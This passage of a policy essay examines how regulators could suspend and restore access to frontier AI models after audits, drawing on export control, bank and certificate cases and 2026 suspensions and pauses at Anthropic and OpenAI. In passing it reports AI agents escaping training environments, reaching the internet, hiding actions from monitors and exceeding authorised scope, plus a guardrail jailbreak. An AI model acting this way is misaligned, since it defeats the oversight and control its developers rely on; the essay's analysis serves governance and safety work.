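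GAO had originally asked for triggers tied to specific unsafe practices, and AI regulators should probably prefer those too. The number of serious incidents a developer reports is a late signal, and the developer partly controls it. Missing logs, overdue tests and recommendations that nobody has acted on would show up earlier, and an auditor can check them directly.

An automatic rule can also make mistakes that an official would notice. In the worked example, automatic suspension after every adverse finding would stop 90 sound developers along with 80 that had a breach. The case for automatic measures is strongest where the facts are easy to check and the measure is easy to reverse. A ban on starting a larger training run until the developer closes its surplus accounts would meet both conditions. A person should decide whether to shut down a model that hospitals use, because that measure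 would not meet both.

### Who decides

Whoever decides on a suspension needs enough technical knowledge to understand the auditor's finding and enough independence to act on it when that is inconvenient. In US export control, a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides whether to put a company on the Entity List, the stricter of the two public lists. The committee adds companies by majority vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). A committee is slower than one official, but a developer with a friend in one department would still have to persuade the others.

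The official who decides on a suspension must also be free of conflicting duties. GAO reviewed checks on exported firearms and found that staff who had promoted American exports to a distributor might later have to inspect it, with no guidance on how to separate the two jobs. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to suspend a model to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American exports. That doesn't disqualify the Secretary, but it is a reason to give the decision to officials who have no role in promoting exports.

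A deadline matters as much as the choice of who decides. If a suspension happens only when an official orders it, the official can refuse by doing nothing, without explaining why. The law could instead make a suspension recommended by the regulator's own staff take effect after ten days unless the official blocks it in writing. The official would keep full discretion, but any decision not to suspend would be on record. The developer would need a chance to be heard during those ten days.

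### How long the developer has to fix the fault

A cure period is the time a developer has to fix a fault after a finding, before the measure takes effect. Export control provides a useful test of one. For more than two years before October 2022, the Chinese government had not let BIS carry out any checks in China. On 7 October, BIS published a rule under which it could add a company to the Entity List because of a government's sustained refusal to cooperate. The same day, Matthew Axelrod, its head of enforcement, set a timetable.

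The foreign government has 60 days from BIS's request to allow the check. If it does not, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters can still sell to the company, but they can no longer use licence exceptions, and where no licence is needed they must first get a signed statement from the buyer. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can start the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters would then need a licence for the goods the list specifies, which for some buyers comes close to a cut-off. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* calculates that a company could go from no listing to the Entity List in a little over four months.

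The policy fixes the timetable but not the outcome. Axelrod (2023) told a Senate committee in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that BIS "may" list the company at each step, and the final step needs a vote by the End-User Review Committee. Like the law on Chinese audit firms, the policy also puts pressure on a government through companies that may have done nothing wrong.

The policy seemed to work quickly. Axelrod reported more than 90 checks in China in the first seven months and said that the policy had led directly to better cooperation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) put the total at over 130 after about a year. It also reported that BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, which showed that BIS would carry out the threat.

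But the end of China's coronavirus lockdowns could also explain the Chinese figures. The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that Axelrod himself dated the improvement from then. The lockdowns ended about two months after the policy, and visits would have become easier in any case. The number of checks is also a poor measure of their quality. According to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a summary of a congressional report, checks in China still need the government's approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years elsewhere.

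The timetable caused some confusion at first. For companies already on the Unverified List because of their government, the second 60 days began on the day of the announcement. Akin Gump points out that BIS had not said which companies these were, so a company could not be sure whether its 60 days had started. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* also warns exporters that a buyer can end up on the list because a receptionist did not pass on a letter. An AI regulator should start the clock only when a named person at the developer has confirmed receipt, and should state exactly which fault the developer has to fix.

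Someone also has to make sure that deadlines are met. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 94 unverified checks from 2022 and 2023 that related to Russia or Belarus. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) policy required staff to add every such buyer to the internal watch list, which BIS said should take days. Staff met that standard in 26 cases. In 15 they had not added the buyer at all, and the longest delay was 706 days. Nineteen buyers were added only after the auditors asked about them. Adding buyers to the public Unverified List was optional, and only 8 of the 94 checks led to a listing. BIS blamed workload and staff turnover. A trigger isn't automatic if it depends on a busy official remembering to fill in a form. For AI, software could at least send the notice and publish the deadline.

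Two periods of 60 days would be too long for most AI faults, because the developer's next model could be on sale before the second period ended. The FRONTIER Act's 14 days for a correction plan is closer to the right length. The time allowed should depend mainly on the repair. Closing 110 accounts takes an afternoon, but rebuilding a logging system might take six weeks, and a developer given only two weeks would do it badly.

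However long the cure period is, the developer should not be able to make the problem worse during it. Bank law limits the growth of an undercapitalised bank while it carries out its plan to restore its capital. A suspension rule could likewise let a developer keep running what it already has but bar it from starting a larger training run or releasing a new model.

Repeat offenders need different treatment, because a developer could close the surplus accounts before each deadline and reopen them afterwards. BIS dealt with a similar risk when it penalised the hard drive maker Seagate for selling to China's Huawei in breach of export controls. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million and accepted a five-year export ban, which BIS put on hold and can activate if the company breaks key terms of the settlement. An AI regulator could likewise hold a suspension in reserve, so that a second breach of the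 same kind triggers it without a new cure period.

### How much stops

Website security offers a way to stop a company's future business while sparing its existing customers. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browser makers such as Google and Mozilla keep lists of the issuers they trust and require those issuers to pass regular independent audits. If a browser maker removes an issuer from its list, its users see a security warning when they visit sites with that issuer's certificates, and the sites have to get certificates elsewhere.

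In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, by default that November. It cited years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Certificates issued before the cut-off continued to work until they expired, so websites had months to find another supplier. Certificate issuers are routinely audited, but Google based its decision mainly on public incident reports rather than audit findings.

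Sparing existing certificates does not always make sense. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created fake certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. If browser makers had spared existing certificates, the fake ones would have kept working. Browser makers instead rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates. The Dutch government had to quickly replace the ones on its own websites, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

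Exempting whatever existed before a cutoff date gives people a reason to backdate things. In 2016, Mozilla found that the Chinese issuer WoSign had backdated certificates to avoid a deadline for retiring an old security method. When Chrome set a cutoff date for Entrust's certificates, it relied on timestamps from independent public logs, which Entrust could not alter.

An AI regulator could copy the gentler approach by letting existing customers keep the model while the developer takes on no new ones, releases nothing new and starts no larger training runs. This would suit the case of the 140 accounts, but not a model that helps its users build weapons, because the existing customers would be part of the danger. If the developer may finish runs it has already started, it has a reason to claim that every run had started before the suspension, so it should register each run with an outside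 body on the day it starts.

| Trigger | What starts it | Automatic or decided | Time to fix the fault | What stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | Capital below a fixed share of assets | Mostly automatic | 45 days to submit a plan; about 90 days at the lowest level | The bank's growth, then the bank | Capital falls late |
| Export-control policy of October 2022 | A government prevents a check | Fixed timetable, decided outcome | 60 days, then 60 more | Simplified exports, then any without a licence | Needs officials who follow up |
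| Certificate distrust | A browser maker loses confidence in an issuer | Decided | From none to several months | New certificates, or all of them | Spared certificates may be unsafe |

None of them starts with the most severe measure except in an emergency. For the 140 accounts, a similar sequence might begin with an automatic ban on larger runs and new releases from the day of the finding. If the surplus accounts were still open after a week, the regulator could halt current training and limit internal use to the staff fixing the problem. It would suspend the public service only with evidence that somebody had copied the weights or that the model itself was dangerous.

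### Stopping without doing damage

An order to halt a training run should let the developer save its progress first. The developer's software regularly saves a copy of the model and whatever else it needs to resume, such as its place in the training data. Halting just after a save loses almost no work, but abruptly cutting off the chips loses all the work since the last save and may corrupt a copy that is still being written.

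The developer should then lock the saved copy away and give the regulator its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so a matching hash when training resumes shows that the developer started from the copy it saved. The developer could still have been training a second copy somewhere else, so the regulator would also need to check how the developer was using its compute.

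Models that work through tools can be partway through a task when the suspension order arrives. An agent might have moved half of a company's records to a new database, for example. Usually the developer should refuse new tasks at once and give agents a short time to finish or undo current ones. If the agents themselves are the problem, as OpenAI's were in the Hugging Face incident, the developer should stop their current tasks at once too.

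Customers need to know which model will be suspended, when, and what they can use instead. The developer's previous model may be an adequate substitute if the audit covered it and found nothing wrong. But a warning also reaches people who misuse the model. If an auditor finds that a model can break into well-protected systems, two weeks' public notice encourages criminals to use it before the suspension. The regulator could have the developer disable the hacking functions immediately and phase out everything else.

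Export officials have a standard exemption for transactions already under way. When BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List in October 2022, goods already being loaded or in transit could proceed under the old terms, provided they left before 7 November. A suspension order could similarly exempt a hospital in the middle of a clinical trial until a fixed date.

The developer's duty to preserve evidence should continue during the suspension, because companies often delete records automatically some weeks after shutting down a service.

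### When auditors soften their findings

An auditor who knows that an adverse finding will take a model offline may soften the finding. The client could lose billions, thousands of customers could lose a service, and the auditor might be wrong. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they doubt that a company will survive the next year. If they say so, lenders may withdraw and the company may fail sooner, so auditors are tempted to wait for more evidence.

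Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether somebody has softened or withheld negative findings, so it is unknown how often this happens in AI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had no power to suspend anything, acknowledged that worry about future access had affected their drafting.

In the worked example of the audit of safeguards across 1,000 developers, softening the penalty from suspension to restriction would reduce the net gain from 300 units to 210. If every adverse finding led to a suspension, the 80 suspensions of developers with a breach would produce a net benefit of 15 units each, or 1,200 in total, and the 90 mistaken ones would produce a loss of 10 each, or 900. If every adverse finding led only to a restriction, the benefit would be 480 and the loss 270. Suspension is therefore the better rule if auditors report honestly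 under both.

Suppose that auditors change half of their adverse findings to clean ones when a suspension would follow, but none when a restriction would. The harsher rule then produces a gain of only 150, which is less than the milder rule produces. The two rules produce equal gains when auditors change 30 per cent of the findings that would lead to suspension. This assumes that auditors are as likely to change a correct finding as a mistaken one. If they mainly changed doubtful findings, the changes would do less harm and might even help.

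Softening also makes clean results less reassuring. In this example, the chance of a breach after a clean audit is about 2 per cent with honest reporting and nearly 7 per cent when half of the adverse findings are softened. Customers could not tell the difference from the report.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both separate the auditor from the decider. This removes part of the pressure on the auditor, who no longer has to weigh what a shutdown would do to customers. Requiring the auditor to report facts in a fixed form, with numbers and dates, also helps, because a figure like "140" is much harder to soften than a word like "serious".

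Separating the auditor from the official who orders a suspension only works if the official has a real choice. Under an automatic trigger, the auditor's finding is in effect the order, even if an official signs it. Automatic triggers are meant to prevent officials from holding back, but if the consequence is too severe, auditors may hold back instead by not making the finding, which is harder to detect. This is another reason to reserve automatic measures for mild steps, such as delaying the next training run by a week, which give an auditor less reason to hesitate.

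Whoever decides whether to suspend access needs the auditor's evidence as well as the conclusion. At the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the officer who visits a buyer recommends a rating and a supervisor makes the final decision. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of these checks and found that supporting records for 111 were missing from the central system. Supervisors were relying on the officer's summary of the trip. If an officer had softened a summary, the supervisor would have had little chance of noticing.

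Even with this separation, the auditor may still depend on the developer for its next contract or its next visit. Central payment, as in Gujarat, would help with the contract. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw the accreditation of firms whose work is poor. An auditor facing that threat has something to lose from a lenient report as well as from a harsh one. The browser maker Mozilla took a similar step after the WoSign affair, when it announced that it would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

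## Review, appeal and the return of access

A developer that has lost access can seek a follow-up review to determine whether access can safely return now that it has fixed the fault. If it disputes the fault, it can appeal to determine whether the suspension was right when it began. A developer that closes its 110 surplus accounts should pass the review even if it loses the appeal. If the auditor had wrongly counted 110 dead accounts that gave no access, the developer should win the appeal without changing anything.

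The regulator should strike the finding from the record if an appeal succeeds, so that it can't count as a first offence later, but keep it if only a review succeeds. The developer should be able to pursue both at once, and repairing a fault should not legally count as admitting it. Otherwise a company that believes it is innocent has a reason to leave the accounts open while it appeals.

The original auditor is usually the best choice for the review because it knows where to look, but it would be a poor judge of an appeal against its own work.

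### What a follow-up review has to settle

The reviewer has to establish that the fault is gone, that the repair works under test, and that an auditor can verify compliance from now on. In the example, the reviewer counts the accounts again, tries to open the weights from a closed account, and asks an administrator for a new account without the required approval. If the administrator agrees, the number of accounts will gradually rise again. The reviewer also checks that the logs would show a thirty-first account next month, because a developer could close every surplus account but move the weights to a system that keeps no logs. That would fix the breach but prevent the auditor from detecting another.

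A repair that passes the test may still not work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of repairs don't work, and that the reviewer catches a bad repair 80 per cent of the time and wrongly fails a good one 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 repairs, 630 of the 700 good ones pass, and so do 60 of the 300 bad ones. About 9 per cent of the developers that regain access would therefore still have the fault.

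If the regulator requires a second test whose errors are independent of the first, only 12 bad repairs pass both tests, along with 567 good ones. The share of passing repairs that still have a fault falls to 2 per cent, but the number of good repairs held back rises from 70 to 133. A reasonable compromise is to restore part of the access after one pass and the rest after two.

Repeated requests make a bad repair more likely to pass review by luck. If the developer can request three reviews in a row, the chance of passing at least one is 49 per cent. Each new request should therefore describe a change the developer has made since the last failure.

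### Burdens, deadlines and expiry

In a follow-up review, the developer should have to show that it has fixed the fault, because it made the repair and holds the records. In an appeal, the regulator should have to show that the evidence supported the suspension, because it took the access away. If the regulator can no longer defend its original finding, the suspension should end, even if the developer has not yet shown that its systems are in order. The regulator should then have to make a new finding before suspending access again.

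The time allowed for a review should depend on the fault. A reviewer can recount accounts in a day or two, but might need a month to test whether a model still deceives its users. In either case, the developer needs a date for the result, because a busy reviewer with no deadline can keep a model offline longer than the review requires.

There also needs to be a rule for what happens if the authority misses the deadline. Orders under the FRONTIER Act lapse unless the Secretary of Commerce renews them, so inaction favours the developer. Access to a dangerous model could therefore return because an official was ill, or because the developer submitted its evidence just before the deadline. The deadline could be extended for as long as the developer is late with something the reviewer has requested. For the most dangerous models, a missed deadline could reduce the suspension to a restriction,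 with full access returning only after a second missed deadline.

Access can be restored in stages, just as it can be suspended in stages. Staff who test the repair need the model first. Existing customers might regain access next, followed by new customers, and permission to start a larger training run might come last. Each stage lets the reviewer learn more about whether the repair works before more people depend on it.

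Monitoring should continue for a fixed period after full reinstatement, with a few unannounced checks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's own expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Requiring similar monitoring indefinitely would be a permanent restriction, so the regulator should say when the requirement ends.

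### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was not based on an independent auditor's findings, but the case is still the best available example of a government suspending access to a frontier model and then restoring it.

Mythos was Anthropic's most advanced model and exceptionally good at exploiting security flaws. Fable was a version with extra guardrails for public use. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that on 12 June, days after Fable's release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter cited national security authorities and told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.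 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

The order did not cover American customers, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to do this to ensure compliance. It presumably could not check the nationality of everyone using a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, especially on the evening the letter came. Its other models stayed available.

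The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud and develops models of its own, so it was not an independent auditor, though it may well have been right.

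Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, in which Fable found a few minor, known security flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

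Anthropic said that narrow jailbreaks affect every model, including Fable, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. This is a strong objection to the standard if the jailbreak really was narrow, but a trick that looks trivial in a demonstration can be the start of a more serious one. An outside auditor could have helped by testing whether the bypass let Fable do anything that rival models could not.

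The two sides stayed in regular contact. Access to Mythos, the more dangerous model, returned first. In late June the government let Anthropic provide it to a small group of selected organisations, which *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) describes as "trusted" US organisations. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

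The public statements on 30 June mention no continuing government limits. Separately, Anthropic had set its own limits, designing Fable as the guarded version and initially confining Mythos to a group of key partners. The government was still interested in controlling access. Gold reports that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default.

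It is unclear whether the controls ended because Anthropic had fixed something or because the government had changed its mind. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable, which sounds like a follow-up review. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also reports that the department had reviewed its national security concerns. But Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding, which suggests that lifting it was more like granting an appeal. Gold says only that the company worked with the government on undisclosed risks before Mythos partly returned. Another developer could not learn from these accounts which jailbreak would bring a similar order or what repair would lift it.

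### Companies that stopped themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work in 2026 and then had to decide when to restart. None of these stops was based on an audit.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume, giving priority to safety research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until OpenAI had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, while some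 smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The post doesn't name an outside party that checked the requirements.

Less than a month later, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses, although OpenAI had announced in August that it was isolating risky work from the internet. The training run did not stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI had said in August that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company had tested its repairs before restarting in August, so the episode is a good reason for a reviewer to keep testing after access returns.

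This time OpenAI published a more definite restart condition. It would never resume training the model that had got out. It would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, ending the September pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI now emphasises offline environments for this work.

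OpenAI itself checked whether its condition had been met. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a difficult route exists. In a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A follow-up review would have checked those fixes.

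OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a score or test that would clear Astra for release.

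Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January, and says that no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the protection of its weights first.

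*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research runs continue in the meantime. The company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, put sensitive training on isolated computers and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. An auditor could check the isolated computers, but the 18,000 figure means little unless we know how many vulnerabilities remain and how bad they are.

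Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, so they cannot tell when the delay ends or whether it happened. It accepts that something probably moved. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is some evidence that the delay is real, but not that the security will be good enough in January. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would find out if it couldn't.

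| Stop | Published restart condition | Who checked it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | Stronger safeguards; for the largest run, also more evidence of alignment | OpenAI; it named no outside checker | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Gap closed and system attacked again | OpenAI, using its own agents | Ended on 1 October, except for one model that will not resume |
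| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None known | Unknown | No public release known |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | None known | No outside checker known | Pause lasted several weeks |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Security and alignment that satisfy Anthropic | Anthropic | Delayed until January or later |

OpenAI's September condition comes closest to what a regulator could use, because OpenAI named a fault and a test. It could serve as a reinstatement condition only if someone other than OpenAI ran the test and the regulator decided beforehand what counts as passing.

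### Suspending first and hearing later

A regulator that thinks a model is dangerous will not want to wait for a hearing. In the United States, the Constitution bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which often means a hearing first. The Supreme Court has allowed exceptions to holding the hearing first, and three of its decisions are closely relevant to suspending access.

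In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits after reading medical reports. He could reply in writing beforehand, but a full hearing came only afterwards. The Court found this sufficient. It weighed how much he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interests, including the cost of extra hearings. He could recover the missed payments if he won, and medical reports were fairly reliable evidence.

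In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court reviewed New York's 15-day suspension of a horse trainer after a test found a drug in one of his horses. The Court accepted that an expert's test result was reliable enough to justify a temporary suspension before a full hearing. But New York law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The Court held that this violated due process.

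In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted a possible wait of 90 days for a decision on a suspension. The FDIC had suspended a bank president after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after the hearing. The Court considered the harm to him from delay, the government's reasons for the delay, and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. The grand jury's decision mattered because it meant an independent body had already found grounds for the charge.

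These limits apply only to the government. If a cloud company cuts off a developer as their contract allows, the developer has whatever appeal the contract provides. Anyone drafting an audit clause in a compute contract should therefore include an appeal in it.

### A disputed audit in court

Suppose the regulator halts a developer's training and internal use on the day the auditor reports 140 accounts. The count is correct, but the developer replies that 110 of the accounts belonged to dormant programs that could open only encrypted files, so the auditor's finding may be wrong.

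The developer's potential loss weighs heavily under *Mathews*. A person who wins back disability benefits gets the missed payments, but nobody can restore a developer's lead or bring back the customers who left. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The developer could explain the dormant accounts in a day, so giving it 24 hours to answer in writing before the suspension would do the public little harm and might prevent a mistake. If a theft looked imminent, the regulator could block the 110 disputed accounts at once and hear arguments about everything else later.

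The auditor's report has the same role as the drug test in *Barchi*. An auditor's own count of log entries is probably reliable enough for a temporary suspension, but a judgement that safeguards don't work is much less reliable. In the invented example of 1,000 audited developers, just over half of the adverse findings were wrong. It would be hard to defend a long suspension on that evidence alone before the developer had a chance to answer.

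A court following *Mallen* would also ask who made the finding. An auditor that the developer chose and pays has reason to be lenient, so an adverse report from it carries some weight. A report from a business partner or a rival needs more checking. A developer that waited 90 days for a decision could lose most of the time its model would spend at the frontier. A hearing within ten days and a ruling within ten more would suit the industry better, at least when the dispute is about records.

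Secret evidence makes an appeal harder, because a developer can't rebut a claim that it hasn't seen. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that even in a national security case, a Chinese-owned company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before a presidential order made it sell wind farms near a US Navy site. On that reasoning, Anthropic had a fair complaint in June about a letter without details. Its chances in court would still have been uncertain. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency, though not from the Constitution. The talks ended the suspension in eighteen days, probably faster than a full lawsuit would have, but they produced no public ruling on whether the order was justified.

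A developer that wins its appeal may regain access but get no compensation, because the US government is generally immune from damages claims over such decisions. An early ruling on whether the suspension should continue during the appeal therefore helps the developer more than a careful judgment a year later. In the case of the 140 accounts, a judge could let training resume within days if the developer kept the disputed accounts closed and let the auditor monitor the logs.

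## Whether access should be suspended

A prompt hearing limits the damage from a mistaken suspension, but people still disagree about whether governments should have this power. Amodei wants them to have it, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him on why he prefers a law to promises: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." On the same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each developer would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

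David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, opposes government efforts to slow AI down. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Meta head Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing AI down is too weak a response and want to ban the most powerful systems.

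The case for a power to suspend has four premises.

1. Some breaches risk harm that no later penalty can repair.
2. Audits detect those breaches well enough to act on.
3. Stopping access averts more harm than it causes.
4. A rule set in advance is more credible than a decision made under pressure.

If all four are true, a regulator that can suspend access will do better than one that can only wait for the harm. Even then, a separate comparison is needed to tell whether suspension is better than a fine or any other measure.

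### Harm that no penalty can repair

The theft of a model's weights is the clearest example. If someone uses one of the 110 surplus accounts to copy the weights, a fine can't undo the theft, and the thief can run the model for years without the developer's safeguards.

In May 2025, Sacks called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry but said people were hyping such concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). There is more evidence now. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that AI companies' badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the US, all before the companies had released the models involved.

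Those attacks show that developers can lose control of what their models do. They are weaker evidence of irreparable harm, because the known damage was of a kind that companies can usually repair. The risk of theft depends less on forecasts about AI. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) links to an October report that researchers from a security start-up got inside Anthropic. That is a bad sign for the security of its model weights, although getting inside a company is not the same as reaching them.

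Most breaches, such as keeping an outdated list of names, do not risk permanent harm, so a rule that justifies suspension by that risk should specify which breaches it covers.

### What audits can detect

Many evaluators doubt that their own methods are good enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they become less accurate as they move from testing a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Each step adds more things that can change the result.

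Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticizes a rule very similar to audit-based suspension. Under that rule, a developer must halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make that argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to let dangerous models through with "a stamp of approval".

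This objection is strong against asking auditors whether a model is safe, but much weaker against asking them whether a developer kept a specific promise, because an auditor can count accounts without a theory of safety. Westover also complains that the rule he attacks leaves out security, so a company could pass the test even if its discoveries were stolen. A suspension triggered by a security finding would cover security failures.

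But answering him this way limits the rule to breaches that are both dangerous and easy to detect, such as surplus access to the weights. A model that hides its intentions might be more dangerous, but auditors can't yet reliably detect one, so the rule would be weakest against the danger that worries many of its supporters most.

The auditor also needs enough staff. In a comment on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that developers could release a model if the government's testing centre missed its deadline. The effectiveness of the testing requirement would therefore depend on the centre's capacity. Understaffed auditors would also weaken a suspension rule, because they would find fewer breaches.

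### Whether stopping does more good than harm

In August, Sacks predicted that a federal body for testing and approving models would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driving licences in America. Freedom Bunker quotes him warning that models would wait in line for their tests and that "China's gonna win if we do this".

The objection that developers would have to queue for approval applies to licensing but not to suspension, which delays only the developer with a finding against it. The risk of the US losing its lead over China is a more serious concern, because the suspended developer could be the one keeping the US ahead.

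According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the American leader is eight months ahead of its best Chinese rival, and the American runner-up is six months ahead. Suspending the leader for three months would cut its lead to five months, but the country's lead would fall only to six because of the runner-up. Suspending every American developer for three months would cut the country's lead to five.

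This depends on Chinese developers continuing at the same speed. Westover thinks much of their progress comes from following American work. If so, slower American progress would slow them too. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

A suspension can also take a model away from people who use it for protection. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A model that finds security flaws helps the engineers who fix them as well as the criminals who exploit them. A regulator could let selected defenders keep access, as the US government eventually did with Mythos 5 in June.

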